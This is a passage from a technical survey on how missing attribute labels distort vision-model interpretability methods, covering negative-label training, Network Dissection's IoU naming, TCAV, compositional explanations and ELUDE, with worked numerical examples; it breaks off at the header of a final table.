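We can use the random check of 200 images to see how the other choices affect the scores. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between the 300 images that show the attribute, so it gives them all the same score, s. Sixty of them are labelled present and 240 are blank, so the loss is lowest when s = 60 / (60 + 240γ). This gives a score of 1 with masking (γ = 0) and 0.2 with blanks as negatives (γ = 1). At 0.2, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would never report the attribute, even though it still ranks every image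 that shows the attribute above every image that does not. Setting γ to 0.05 raises the score to 0.83.

In the example of the two unevenly checked classes, filling the blanks with negatives would produce scores of 0.8 and 0.1 for the same visible attribute if the network could tell the classes apart. This is a form of leakage, because the score now depends on the class as well as the attribute. Weak negatives with γ = 0.05 would change the scores to 0.99 and 0.69, which reduces the difference but does not remove it.

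These scores were measured at the end of training. *Large Loss Matters in Weakly Supervised Multi-Label Classification* (2022) found that a network trained with blanks as negatives learns the correct labels first and memorises the false absences later. A concept is therefore probably present if its label is blank and the loss for that label is unusually large. The paper proposes three ways of modifying such labels during training.

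How much the choice matters depends on how many concepts each image contains. Cole and colleagues took fully labelled image sets and kept only one randomly chosen positive label per image. They scored classifiers by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when images with a concept are ranked above those without it. On photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, linear classifiers scored 86.7 with all the labels and 84.2 with one label per image and blanks treated as negatives. On the 312 attributes of CUB, the score fell from 29.1 to 17.2. The average bird has more than 30 attributes, so treating blanks as negatives wrongly marked about 30 attributes as absent in each image.

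Better treatment of the blanks recovered little of this loss. Using weak negatives gave a score of 17.9 on CUB, and even a classifier given all the true absences along with the single positive label reached only 19.4. Most of the loss therefore came from having so few positive labels, which no treatment of blanks can replace. Cole and colleagues also note that real annotators would not choose a positive label at random, and might prefer familiar kinds of object or overlook small ones.

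Overall scores can also hide large differences between kinds of attribute. In 2023, *Vision-language Assisted Attribute Learning* compared masking blanks with treating them as negatives on a cleaned version of VAW. The overall mAP was almost equal, at 61.2 for masking and 61.4 for negatives. But treating blanks as negatives scored higher on colours (60.8 against 53.0) and lower on rare attributes (40.9 against 44.9). One likely reason is that an object with one recorded colour usually lacks most of the others, so blanks for colours are mostly true absences. A rare attribute has few positive labels, and a few false absences can cancel out much of their effect on training. The paper's own method used a vision-language model to pick out blanks that might be positives, masked a random selection of them and counted the rest as negatives. This raised the overall score to 64.1.

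### Inferring absences from other attributes

Pham and colleagues added absences to VAW without asking anyone to look at more images, by using the fact that some attributes exclude each other. A clean object, for example, is not dirty. They sorted the attributes into types such as colour and material, and used two databases of word relations to find which attributes overlap and which are opposites. When an object has a recorded attribute, their rule marks every other attribute of the same type as absent unless the two overlap. "Wooden" therefore rules out most materials but not "wicker". They also looked at how often attributes occur together to find further overlaps, such as "white" and "beige", which annotators often confuse.

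The rule added 5.9 million absences to the training labels, about 15 times as many as people had recorded. It raised mAP from 65.9 to 67.7 on Pham and colleagues' strongest basic model. The added absences raised the share of the training table that was filled in only from about 0.5% to 5%. Pham and colleagues treated the remaining blanks as negatives with a very small weight, which also helped.

The rule can fail when an object has several attributes of the same type. If an annotator labels a red and blue kite only as red, the rule will mark blue as absent. This matters more for explanations than for overall accuracy, because an analyst may be interested in exactly those objects that combine attributes. Inferred absences should be marked separately in the table, so that they can be used to train a detector but excluded when testing it.

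### Scoring a detector on verified labels

The safest test of a detector uses only images where someone has confirmed that the concept is present or absent. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) built a large object-detection dataset on this principle, because checking every image for each of its more than 1,000 kinds of object was impractical. With so many kinds, some also overlap. If annotators have labelled a toy deer only as a toy, a detector that correctly outputs "deer" will be marked wrong.

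Gupta and colleagues gave each kind of object its own sets of verified positive and negative images. To collect the negatives, they drew images at random from outside the positive set and asked up to five people whether the object appeared in them. If anyone said yes, they rejected the image. They continued until the negatives for that object amounted to 1% of the dataset. Images outside both sets do not affect a detector's score for that object. The detector is not given the sets, so it has to search every image for every kind of object.

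Positive images can also be incompletely labelled. In about 9% of cases, annotators did not outline every example of the object, often because there was a crowd of them. The scoring then ignores extra detections of that object in the image but still requires the detector to find the outlined ones.

To test the design, Gupta and colleagues took three detectors trained on COCO, an older dataset with complete labels for 80 kinds of object, and scored them with both the complete and the sparse labels. The average precision of their boxes was 38.2, 40.6 and 47.8 with the complete labels, and 38.8, 40.9 and 48.6 with the sparse ones. This is strong evidence that sparse labels are enough for evaluation if the absences they record are verified.

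Ramanathan and colleagues extended the method to parts in PACO. If annotators have verified that an image contains no dog, any "dog leg" a model finds there counts as an error, since the part cannot be there without the animal. Pham and colleagues ignore predictions for unlabelled attributes when they score models on VAW.

Precision depends on the base rate, so verified sets alone can't show how precise a detector would be in ordinary use. The detector in the earlier example fires on 90% of images with the attribute and about 4% of those without it. On 100 verified positives and 100 verified negatives, its precision would be 95%. In a collection where 5% of images show the attribute, only about half of its detections would be correct. Gupta and colleagues saw a smaller drop, of about two points in average precision, when they increased the number of negative images from 50 to 5,000. To estimate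 precision in ordinary use, an analyst also needs the base rate, which has to come from a random check.

### How class accuracy hides mistaken absences

Concept bottleneck models raise a further difficulty because researchers often judge them by how well they predict the class. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares masking blank labels with treating them as negatives in such a model for ImageNet. A language model listed relevant concepts for each of the 1,000 classes, and 4,751 concepts remained after filtering. The object detector OWLv2 then searched each training image only for the concepts listed for its class. The labels for all other concepts were blank because the detector never checked for them, and the class alone determined which concepts it checked.

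Shi and colleagues trained the model twice, changing only how it treated these blanks. Accuracy was 81.91% when the blanks counted as negatives and 81.44% when they were masked. Judged by accuracy alone, the choice seems to matter little, and counting blanks as negatives might even seem preferable.

The concept scores were very different, with an average of 106 more unqueried concepts per image scoring above 0.5 in the masked model. To check whether these concepts were present, people reviewed 453 image-concept pairs from 151 images. They judged the concept to be present in 72.9% of the pairs sampled from high-scoring concepts that had not been queried with OWLv2, compared with 90.7% of the pairs in which OWLv2 had reported a detection. The 72.9% applies only to high-scoring concepts, not to blanks in general, but it shows that many of the assumed absences were false. It also means that about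 a quarter of the masked model's high scores for unqueried concepts were wrong.

Another test shows that these concepts affected the output. When Shi and colleagues removed the scores of all unqueried concepts, 30.63% of the masked model's predictions on 50,000 test images changed. Its accuracy fell only from 81.44% to 80.86%, because most of the changes cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The same removal raised the accuracy of the model trained with negatives to 86.46%. However, it requires knowing which concepts belong to the image's true class, which reveals much of the answer, so it can't be used to improve predictions in practice. Shi and colleagues present it only as a diagnostic.

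Class accuracy can hide such errors because concept scores can help separate classes without being correct. Suppose that cows and horses both stand on grass in 80% of their photographs, but "grass" is on the concept list only for cows. If blanks count as negatives, the training labels will have grass in 80% of the cow images and none of the horse images. The model can lower its loss by giving grass a high score for cows and a low score for horses. This score separates the two animals well, but the explanations for the model's correct answers will falsely list grass as present for cows and absent for horses. With masking, the horse images have no label for grass, and the score is more likely to depend on whether grass is in the image. That makes it less useful for telling the animals apart, so the model with the false explanations may be more accurate.

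The model can also be wrong about hundreds of concepts without changing its answer, because it adds up only the five that contribute most to each class's score. An analyst who uses the full list of concept scores to describe an image would still encounter those errors.

Shi and colleagues recommend masking when concept labels are incomplete, although they treat blanks as negatives in their main results. Masking does not correct mistakes in the labels that remain. In a separate test on 236 pairs of phrases, OWLv2 detected 99.6% of the phrases that matched the image. It also detected 97.0% of the phrases that named the same things but described the wrong action or state, such as a dog resting beside a frisbee when the image showed it jumping to catch one.

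## Naming units and directions inside a network with labelled concepts

Missing labels can also change the names that analysts give to parts of an already trained network. In Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017), a unit's name depends on how well its strongest responses overlap with the labelled regions. If annotators marked only some of the wheels in an image set, a unit that responds to wheels will seem to match them poorly and may get another name or none.

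### How a unit gets its name

The method needs a mask for each concept, which is the set of pixels labelled with it. Broden supplies these masks. The procedure for one unit has six steps:

1. Run the network on every image in the probe dataset and store the unit's response map for each one.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of all the numbers in these maps exceed. This is the unit's threshold, and every unit has its own.
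3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image by filling in values between the original ones. (A map from AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 13 × 13 numbers.)
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and inside the concept's mask, and divide by the number that are in either. Both counts are totals over many images. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.
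6. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels in total, a concept covers 1,000 pixels, and 600 pixels are in both. The IoU is 600 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 600) = 0.43. Now suppose that annotators labelled only part of the concept, and that the overlap shrinks by the same share:

| Share of the concept labelled | Labelled pixels | Overlap | Pixels in either | IoU | Labelled pixels where the unit fires |
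|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | 600 | 1,400 | 0.43 | 60% |
| half | 500 | 300 | 1,200 | 0.25 | 60% |
| a tenth | 100 | 60 | 1,040 | 0.058 | 60% |
| a twentieth | 50 | 30 | 1,020 | 0.029 | 60% |

The unit behaves identically in every row, but in the last row its score falls below 0.04, so it is no longer named. This happens when annotators have labelled less than about 7% of the concept.

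Few units start with an IoU as high as 0.43. Mu and Andreas (2020) found in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* that the best IoU averaged 0.059 across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. A unit and a concept that each cover 1,000 pixels have this IoU if they share 111 pixels. Losing half of the concept's labels lowers it to 0.038, so a typical unit could lose its name in an image set that most people would consider well labelled.

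The unit can also get the wrong name. Suppose the concept in the table is "wheel", and the unit also overlaps with 700 of the 5,000 pixels labelled "car", for an IoU of 0.13. The unit is named "wheel" when the wheel labels are complete, but "car" when only a tenth of them are available, because its IoU with "wheel" falls to 0.058. The analyst would see no sign of the error, because 0.13 is well above the threshold.

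Images can also lack a whole type of label, so Bau and colleagues score a concept only on images with at least one label of its type. A unit that responds to wood will also fire on wooden tables in images without material labels, and counting those pixels would increase the union but not the overlap. If a tenth of the images had material labels, counting all the images would reduce an IoU of 0.43 to 0.058, as in the table. With the restriction, the unit fires on 100 pixels, the concept covers 100 and 60 overlap, which gives an IoU of 0.43, as long as those images are typical. The restriction does not correct for labels missing within an image that has others of the same type, such as when the annotator outlined the wooden table but missed the wooden floor.

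### Missing labels and names that are too narrow

The last column of the table shows the unit's recall, which stays at 60% because it is measured only within the labelled area. Recall has a serious drawback as a basis for naming units, even though it might seem better suited to sparse labels.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate it with six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on pets. If we treat the unit as a detector of each concept in turn, its scores are:

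| Name | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect recall, and "animal" is too broad but has perfect precision. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they treat the name as a prediction of the unit's response.) Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others. If the vocabulary lacked "pet", the unit's name would be "dog", with a fairly high IoU of 0.67.

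Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways to score a unit's name. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, and checked whether the score fell. In a second test, they added labels to imitate a name that is too broad. IoU and four other measures passed both tests, but many popular measures failed at least one.

A good score has to fall when half the labels are removed, because otherwise it could not separate "dog" from "pet". When labels are sparse, the score falls in the same way if the name is right but annotators missed half of the examples. The two cases can produce exactly the same labels, so no score computed from those labels can distinguish them. An analyst has to look at the images where the unit fires outside the labelled area, and high recall with a low IoU is a good reason to do so.

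### Do the names mean anything?

Bau and colleagues asked online raters to judge the names given to units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the strongest responses highlighted, and answered whether a word or phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and some from people who had looked at the unit's top images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that the raters did not know the source of each phrase.

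In the last convolutional layer, raters judged 71% of Network Dissection's names to be descriptive, compared with 91% of the names people gave. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Nearly all the describable units in the first layer respond to colours and textures, and Bau and colleagues attribute the low score to Broden having too few such concepts. The percentages exclude 62 of the 256 units in the last layer and 39 of the 96 in the first, for which people had found no valid description.

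This kind of test measures precision, because raters see only the images on which the unit responds most. They would have accepted "animal" for the pet unit. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) instead used an image generator to make pictures of whatever the name described, and compared the unit's responses to these pictures with its responses to ordinary photographs. Across several naming methods, names for lower layers were again less accurate. However, the two scores they used are among those that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks, so some names may have scored well despite being too broad or too narrow.

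With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, random mixtures of units may match concepts as well as individual units do. Bau and colleagues tested this by using a rotation to replace the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. A rotation loses no information, because a later layer could reverse it. The number of distinct concepts that matched at least one channel fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. This is strong evidence that training tends to line up concepts with individual units, although mixtures of units could have carried the same information. However, the random mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original units, so a match alone does not prove that a unit is special.

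In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the IoU threshold of 0.04 surprisingly low and points out that even the best published examples reach only about 0.3. In the network with the most named units, up to 37 units match "airplane", and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit.

The IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit and a concept cover equal areas, they reach it when only 7.7% of the unit's strongest responses fall on the concept. Still, some low values result from the method itself. Since each unit fires on about 0.5% of the total area, its IoU with a concept that covers 5% of the area cannot exceed 0.1, even if every response is inside the concept. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5% of the area and overlapped only by chance, their IoU would be about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. Bau and colleagues report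 that other thresholds change how many units get names but not how networks rank against each other. That supports comparisons between networks, but does little to show whether unit 115 detects beds.

### Removing a unit to see whether the network uses it

Freiesleben also objects that a match does not show that the network uses the unit. Ablation tests this by switching the unit off and measuring what changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) does this for an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Zeroing the weights of a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms.

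For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%, and the largest drop was 50%. Some of these drops must be noise, because each is the largest across 365 classes and each class had only 200 test images. But noise would not explain why the affected classes tend to be related to what the unit responds to. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls, for example, mostly lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

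Freiesleben finds these effects too small to be convincing, and guesses that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes this guess less certain. For each class, they removed units one at a time, choosing whichever did the most damage. Removing ten units this way lowered accuracy on the class by more than 40% on average, while removing random units had almost no effect. But they chose these units for their effect, not their labels. Across all units, a higher IoU was only moderately associated with a larger accuracy drop on any single class, and units with a *lower* IoU tended to matter more for overall accuracy.

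A unit's name and the result of ablating the unit are separate evidence, and an analyst needs both before claiming that a network relies on its bed unit. Even then, the unit may also respond to things other than beds, and ablation removes those responses too.

### Concept activation vectors

A network may also spread a concept over many units, so that no single one matches it well. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, look for a direction in the space of features instead, with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). It needs no masks. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output, an analyst takes these steps:

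1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped textures, and a set of negatives, usually random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the responses in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the zebra score would change after a tiny step along this vector. If v is the vector and g is the gradient (the list of rates at which the zebra score changes with each response in the layer), this sensitivity is the sum of the products of their entries, g · v.
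5. Report the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. This is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means that more of the concept raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra image, and a score near 0 means that more of the concept lowers the zebra score for nearly every one. The method needs few labelled images; Kim and colleagues used only 30 per concept, taken from a search engine, to show that one network associates dumbbells with arms.

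"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV in a case where the right answer is roughly known. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them that were wrong at varying rates. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely followed that accuracy. People who looked at heatmaps of the same networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is encouraging for TCAV, but a printed word is much easier to separate from its surroundings than most attributes are.

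### How the negatives change the meaning

Attributes rarely occur alone, so the vector can also reflect whatever else distinguishes the positive examples from the negative ones. Suppose a layer has just two features, one for stripes and one for cloth. The striped examples are all photographs of fabric and average 1 on both features, while the random photographs average 0 on both. If the vector points from one average to the other, it points equally towards stripes and cloth. If the zebra score rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in the stripes feature and falls by 2 for each increase of 1 in the cloth feature, a small step along the vector lowers the score. The TCAV score for "striped" is then 0, and the analyst wrongly concludes that stripes lower the zebra score.

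If the network and the striped images stay the same but the negatives are plain and dotted fabrics instead, the negatives average 0 for stripes and 1 for cloth. The vector then points towards stripes alone, and the TCAV score is 1.

Kim and colleagues use this effect deliberately in what they call relative vectors. They take the negatives for "striped" from dotted and meshed textures, so the vector captures what sets stripes apart from other patterns. This makes the test narrower, since it measures only whether stripes matter more than dots or mesh. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in the image set, so a "basketball" vector may really represent orange. Adding oranges and traffic cones to the negatives would help separate the two. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that TCAV scores may depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary choice" of negatives.

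Blank labels make negatives harder to choose, because an analyst who takes them from images with a blank for "striped" will include some striped things by accident. In the example, if half of the negatives were striped animals, the negatives would average 0.5 for stripes and 0 for cloth, and the vector's cloth component would be twice its stripes component. Striped fabrics among the negatives would do less harm, since they would bring the two averages closer together without changing the direction between them.

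Inspecting what the vector has captured is a partial safeguard. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how close they were to a vector for "CEO", the three closest were all pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

### What repeated runs can and cannot catch

Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even if the "concept" set contains only random photographs. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each with a new random set of negatives. They keep the concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of a well-known network, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebras.

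*Explaining Explainability* (2024) recommends a slightly different comparison, between the scores obtained with 30 sets of negatives and the scores of vectors trained to separate one random set from another. This is safer because the scores of random vectors usually, but not always, average close to 0.5.

Repeating the run with different random sets of photographs exposes vectors that depend on which set was drawn, but not a bias that all the sets share. In the example with stripes and cloth, every random set would contain little fabric, so every run would give a score near 0 and the wrong conclusion would pass the test.

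TCAV scores can also be unstable because a sensitivity of 0.001 counts the same as one of 5. *α-TCAV* (2026) finds that this can make the score vary a great deal, and that in some cases the variance never shrinks to zero. The problem is easiest to see in the last layer of features before a linear classifier, where the gradient is the same for every image. All the zebras then have the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score must be 0 or 1. If that sensitivity is close to zero, small changes in the vector will flip the score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual remedy of splitting the random images into several sets and averaging the scores. The individual runs are still worth reporting, because an average of 0.5 could mean either that half the zebras respond to stripes or that the score was 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest.

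The direction that best separates two sets of images is not always the direction in which the concept changes the features. For example, a classifier trained to separate striped images from others can use a feature unrelated to stripes to cancel out noise in a feature that is related, and the unrelated feature then becomes part of the concept's vector. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that such noise made the influence of "wing" appear negative in the network VGG16, when it was actually positive. In ResNet18, every method of computing the vector worked perfectly. An analyst usually won't know in advance whether their network has this problem.

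### Describing a unit with a formula

Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's masks and IoU but allowed names to be logical formulas. In the example with six pictures, the formula "dog OR cat" would describe the unit perfectly even if the vocabulary lacked "pet". With the 1,105 concepts they used, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT, which is far too many to try. They instead built formulas up gradually, combining each of the ten best so far with every concept, keeping the ten best results and repeating.

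Across the scene classifier's 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Network Dissection named one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula listed pitches, baseball fields and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, and excluded football fields. It had an IoU of 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports grounds in general. When the right label is missing, Network Dissection assigns a related one, such as "bullring".

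Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some formulas looked like nonsense but had a common theme. For example, the images for the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all showed vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. An analyst who saw only the formula would probably have put this unit among the 31%.

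Longer formulas need some caution. The best formula of up to ten concepts can never score worse than the best single concept, so part of any rise in score may be a chance fit to the probe dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring an explanation on different images from those used to find it. Excluding a concept also depends on complete labels. The exclusion in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is fairly safe because a program assigned a colour to every pixel, but "NOT railing", in the formula for the sports unit, is true wherever an annotator failed to outline a railing.

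Later work has improved the search. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's responses into ranges and finds a formula for each, because a unit may respond weakly to one thing and strongly to another. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks IoU into smaller quantities so that the search is guaranteed to find the best formula. Both methods are still limited to concepts that someone has labelled.

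### Replacing human masks with a model's

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human-annotated masks. The analyst writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts arbitrary words assigns each pixel to the concept that fits best. The search for formulas then runs as before, with at most three concepts per formula and five ranges of response.

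To see whether anything was lost, they explained the 512 units of a scene classifier twice, once with human masks and once with the model's, using the same images and the same list of concepts:

| Range of response | IoU, human masks | IoU, model masks | Concepts shared by the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| third | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
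| fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the model's masks cause no significant loss of quality. The IoU figures support this less strongly than they appear to, because each explanation is scored against the same masks used to produce it. If the segmentation model and the scene classifier confuse the same objects, a wrong name could score very well. The agreement in the last column is more informative. It is high in the lower ranges, where the search often falls back on default formulas that give little information about the unit. In the highest range, which analysts normally use to name a unit, almost half of the concepts differ.

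They also asked 100 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, explanations for the highest range. Both kinds of mask scored 3.53 for how many of the named concepts appeared in the highlighted areas. The model's masks scored slightly higher for having the right level of detail (3.19 against 2.98), but the gap is small given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 1. The two methods' explanations were for different units, so the ratings cannot show which name was better when the methods disagreed.

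Many of the disagreements were harmless. One unit was labelled "CD player" with the human masks and "video player" with the model's, and both names probably refer to the same kind of box. Others were mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled as arcade machines. In other cases the two names had little in common, but the highlighted areas showed similar patterns that neither vocabulary had a word for.

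The method is most useful where no suitable masks exist. For a classifier of bird species, La Rosa and Gilpin listed species, colours and parts, including phrases like "blue bird's wing", and used the model to find them in CUB's photographs. People rated the resulting concepts 4.30 for relevance to telling birds apart. Concepts from masks that people had drawn on a set of scene photographs scored 1.51, and gave some units names like "pool table".

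However, the segmentation model has to assign every pixel to a concept on its list. Human annotators leave an object's pixels blank if they have no word for it, which lowers the IoU of the right name. The model instead assigns those pixels to some other concept, whose mask is then wrong. If a unit responds to tanks and the list has no "tank", the unit may get the name "arcade machine" with a fairly high IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin added "background" and "other" to their lists for such pixels, but how well this works depends on how the segmentation model was trained.

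If the list contains both "animal" and "cat", the model can give each cat only one of those labels, so they recommend separate lists for different levels of detail. Adding a word can change the masks of every other concept on the same list, so they must all be generated again. The models were also trained mainly on phrases about objects and are poor at finding patterns. This is a particular problem for attributes such as "striped", for which Broden has no outlines either.

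## Explaining predictions as a weighted sum of attributes, and measuring what is left over

A unit's name does not show how much it contributes to an output. Another approach is to write each class score as a weighted sum of attributes, like the list of objects for "bedroom". The sum rarely accounts for everything a model does, so an analyst must also measure what is left over and check whether missing labels have distorted the weights.

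### Fitting weights to a model's outputs

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the probe dataset and record its output for each image. The correct classes play no part, because the explanation should reproduce the model's mistakes too.
2. Set some images aside for testing.
3. On the other images, fit a linear classifier that predicts the model's output from the attribute labels, with an L1 penalty to remove attributes that add little.
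4. Read the weights, and count how often the linear classifier matches the model on the test images.

The inputs are the recorded labels, coded as 1 for present and 0 for everything else. A 1 or 0 leaves much less room for leakage than a concept score such as 0.83, but this coding turns every blank into an absence.

The share of predictions reproduced, counted in step 4, means little on its own. If a model outputs "home" for 60% of the images, an explanation that ignores the attributes and always predicts "home" will reproduce 60% of the outputs. To find an upper limit, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a second linear classifier on the same images, using the network's own features instead of the labels. The features contain everything that the network's last layer uses, so the labels are unlikely to do better.

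This ceiling is usually below 100%. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the labelled images, which came from a different collection than the network's training images. Merging many classes into a few groups may lower the ceiling further, because the highest of several linear scores is not a linear score.

### Splitting a class direction into concepts

The last layer of most classifiers already has a list of weights for each class, but these weights apply to features without names. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, rewrite the list in terms of labelled concepts. If w is the direction of a class in the space of features, and q₁, q₂ and so on are the directions of concepts, the method looks for weights s₁, s₂ and so on such that:

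w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + r

The residual, r, is the part of the class direction that the chosen concepts cannot express. The method adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual. It allows only positive weights, because Zhou and colleagues consider the absence of a concept harder to understand than its presence.

Suppose a layer has two features, and the direction for "topiary garden" is (3, 4). The only available concept is "hedge", with the direction (1, 0), so the decomposition is 3 × hedge plus a residual of (0, 4). A photograph with the features (2, 1) has a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, of which hedge contributes 6 and the residual 4. A photograph with the features (1, 2) has a score of 11, of which hedge contributes 3 and the residual 8. The class direction is the same for both photographs, but the residual's share of the score rises from 40% to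 73%.

In a real example from the paper, hedge contributes 21% of the score for a topiary garden, followed by palm (7.6%), tail (6.6%) and brush (5.7%). Sheep contributes 4.5%, and the residual accounts for 46%. For a living room, wall contributes 24.8%, sofa 9.3% and table 6.3%, with 40.2% left over. Across the classes of a ResNet50, a larger convolutional network that Zhou and colleagues trained on scenes, the average residual was 65.9%, even though they had 660 object and part concepts to choose from. (Ramaswamy and colleagues quote 65.9% as the share explained, but it is the share left over.)

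Some of this residual must come from missing concepts, and some probably arises because the method doesn't allow negative weights. If sky lowers the score for "bedroom", that effect stays in the residual. Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might never reach zero, no matter how large the vocabulary is, because a network may use visual features that don't match any natural human concept.

The method decomposes the network's own weights, which is an advantage over fitting new weights that imitate its outputs. But the name of each concept direction still depends on the labels. Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on Broden's outlines, with 20 negative examples for every positive one, and repeatedly searched for negatives that were difficult for the classifier. If an annotator forgot to outline a hedge, the classifier would probably detect it anyway, so this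 search would tend to select it as a difficult negative. Missing labels could therefore do more damage than if the negatives were chosen at random.

When an explanation includes an unexpected attribute, it is hard to tell whether the attribute is misnamed or the network really uses it. In another example, "airplane" contributed to the network VGG16's correct prediction of "crosswalk", which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. The "airplane" direction may equally be responding to tarmac, which appears in most photographs of parked aircraft.

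### ELUDE: named attributes first, then a small remainder

ELUDE, the 2022 method that reproduced indoor and outdoor outputs from six labels, also splits an explanation into a named and an unnamed part. It allows negative weights, and it tries to make the unnamed part small enough for someone to inspect. If ŷ is the network's output for an image, A its attribute labels and f its features, the fitting has two stages:

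- Stage 1 finds attribute weights W that minimise the cross-entropy between ŷ and the scores W × A, plus an L1 penalty on W.
- Stage 2 keeps W fixed and finds U and V that minimise the cross-entropy between ŷ and the scores W × A + V × U × f.

U reduces the features to a few numbers, and V gives each number a weight for every class. The rank is how many numbers U produces. The experiments use a ResNet18, where a rank of 8 reduces 512 features to 8 unnamed directions.

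Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the stages in this order because a joint fit could copy the network's last layer without using the attributes. Without the limit on the rank, the remainder could be as hard to understand as the original network.

To choose the rank, they first find how many directions would reproduce the network without any attributes, then subtract the number of attributes that stage 1 kept. For a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups, this gave a rank of 32 − 29 = 3. The subtraction assumes that each attribute replaces one direction, which proved too optimistic. With 4 directions, the explanation reproduced just over 70% of the outputs, and it needed 8 to exceed 75%, close to the ceiling of 78.0%.

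The 29 attributes alone reproduced 46.2% of the predictions, a much weaker result than for indoor and outdoor scenes, where six attributes came within two points of the ceiling. Both experiments used the same network and the same candidate attributes, so whether an image set has enough attributes depends on which outputs they are supposed to explain.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to interpret the remainder by finding the images that scored highest and lowest on each direction. One direction picked out castle-like buildings, and others seemed to correspond to shop windows, golf courses and people eating. These are good candidates for new labels. Some directions only picked out a type of scene within a group, such as galleries among indoor cultural scenes, which gives little idea of what the network responds to.

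With all 365 scene classes, the network predicted 121 scenes more than 25 times each. For 46 of these, the attributes never reproduced the network's output. They reproduced over 80% of the outputs for only eight scenes, including bedroom, kitchen and street. Even adding 64 unnamed directions raised the overall share of reproduced outputs to only a little over 70%.

The results for birds were also poor. On CUB, 112 attributes reproduced 26.6% of the outputs of a ResNet18 that classified 200 species, and 29.4% of those of a concept bottleneck model, which is supposed to base its decisions on those attributes. These figures are far above chance, but we can't tell from them how little the networks rely on attributes, because the fit had only about 17 training images per species and a single worker labelled each image's attributes. If identifying a species took five attributes and each label were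 right 80% of the time, all five would be right for only about a third of the birds.

### Why the attributes fail for some classes

The overall figure of 46.2% for the 16 groups conceals a range from 99% to zero. The table shows nine of the groups, with the attributes that had the largest weights, positive or negative, in alphabetical order:

| Scene group | Outputs reproduced | Attributes with the largest weights |
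|---|---|---|
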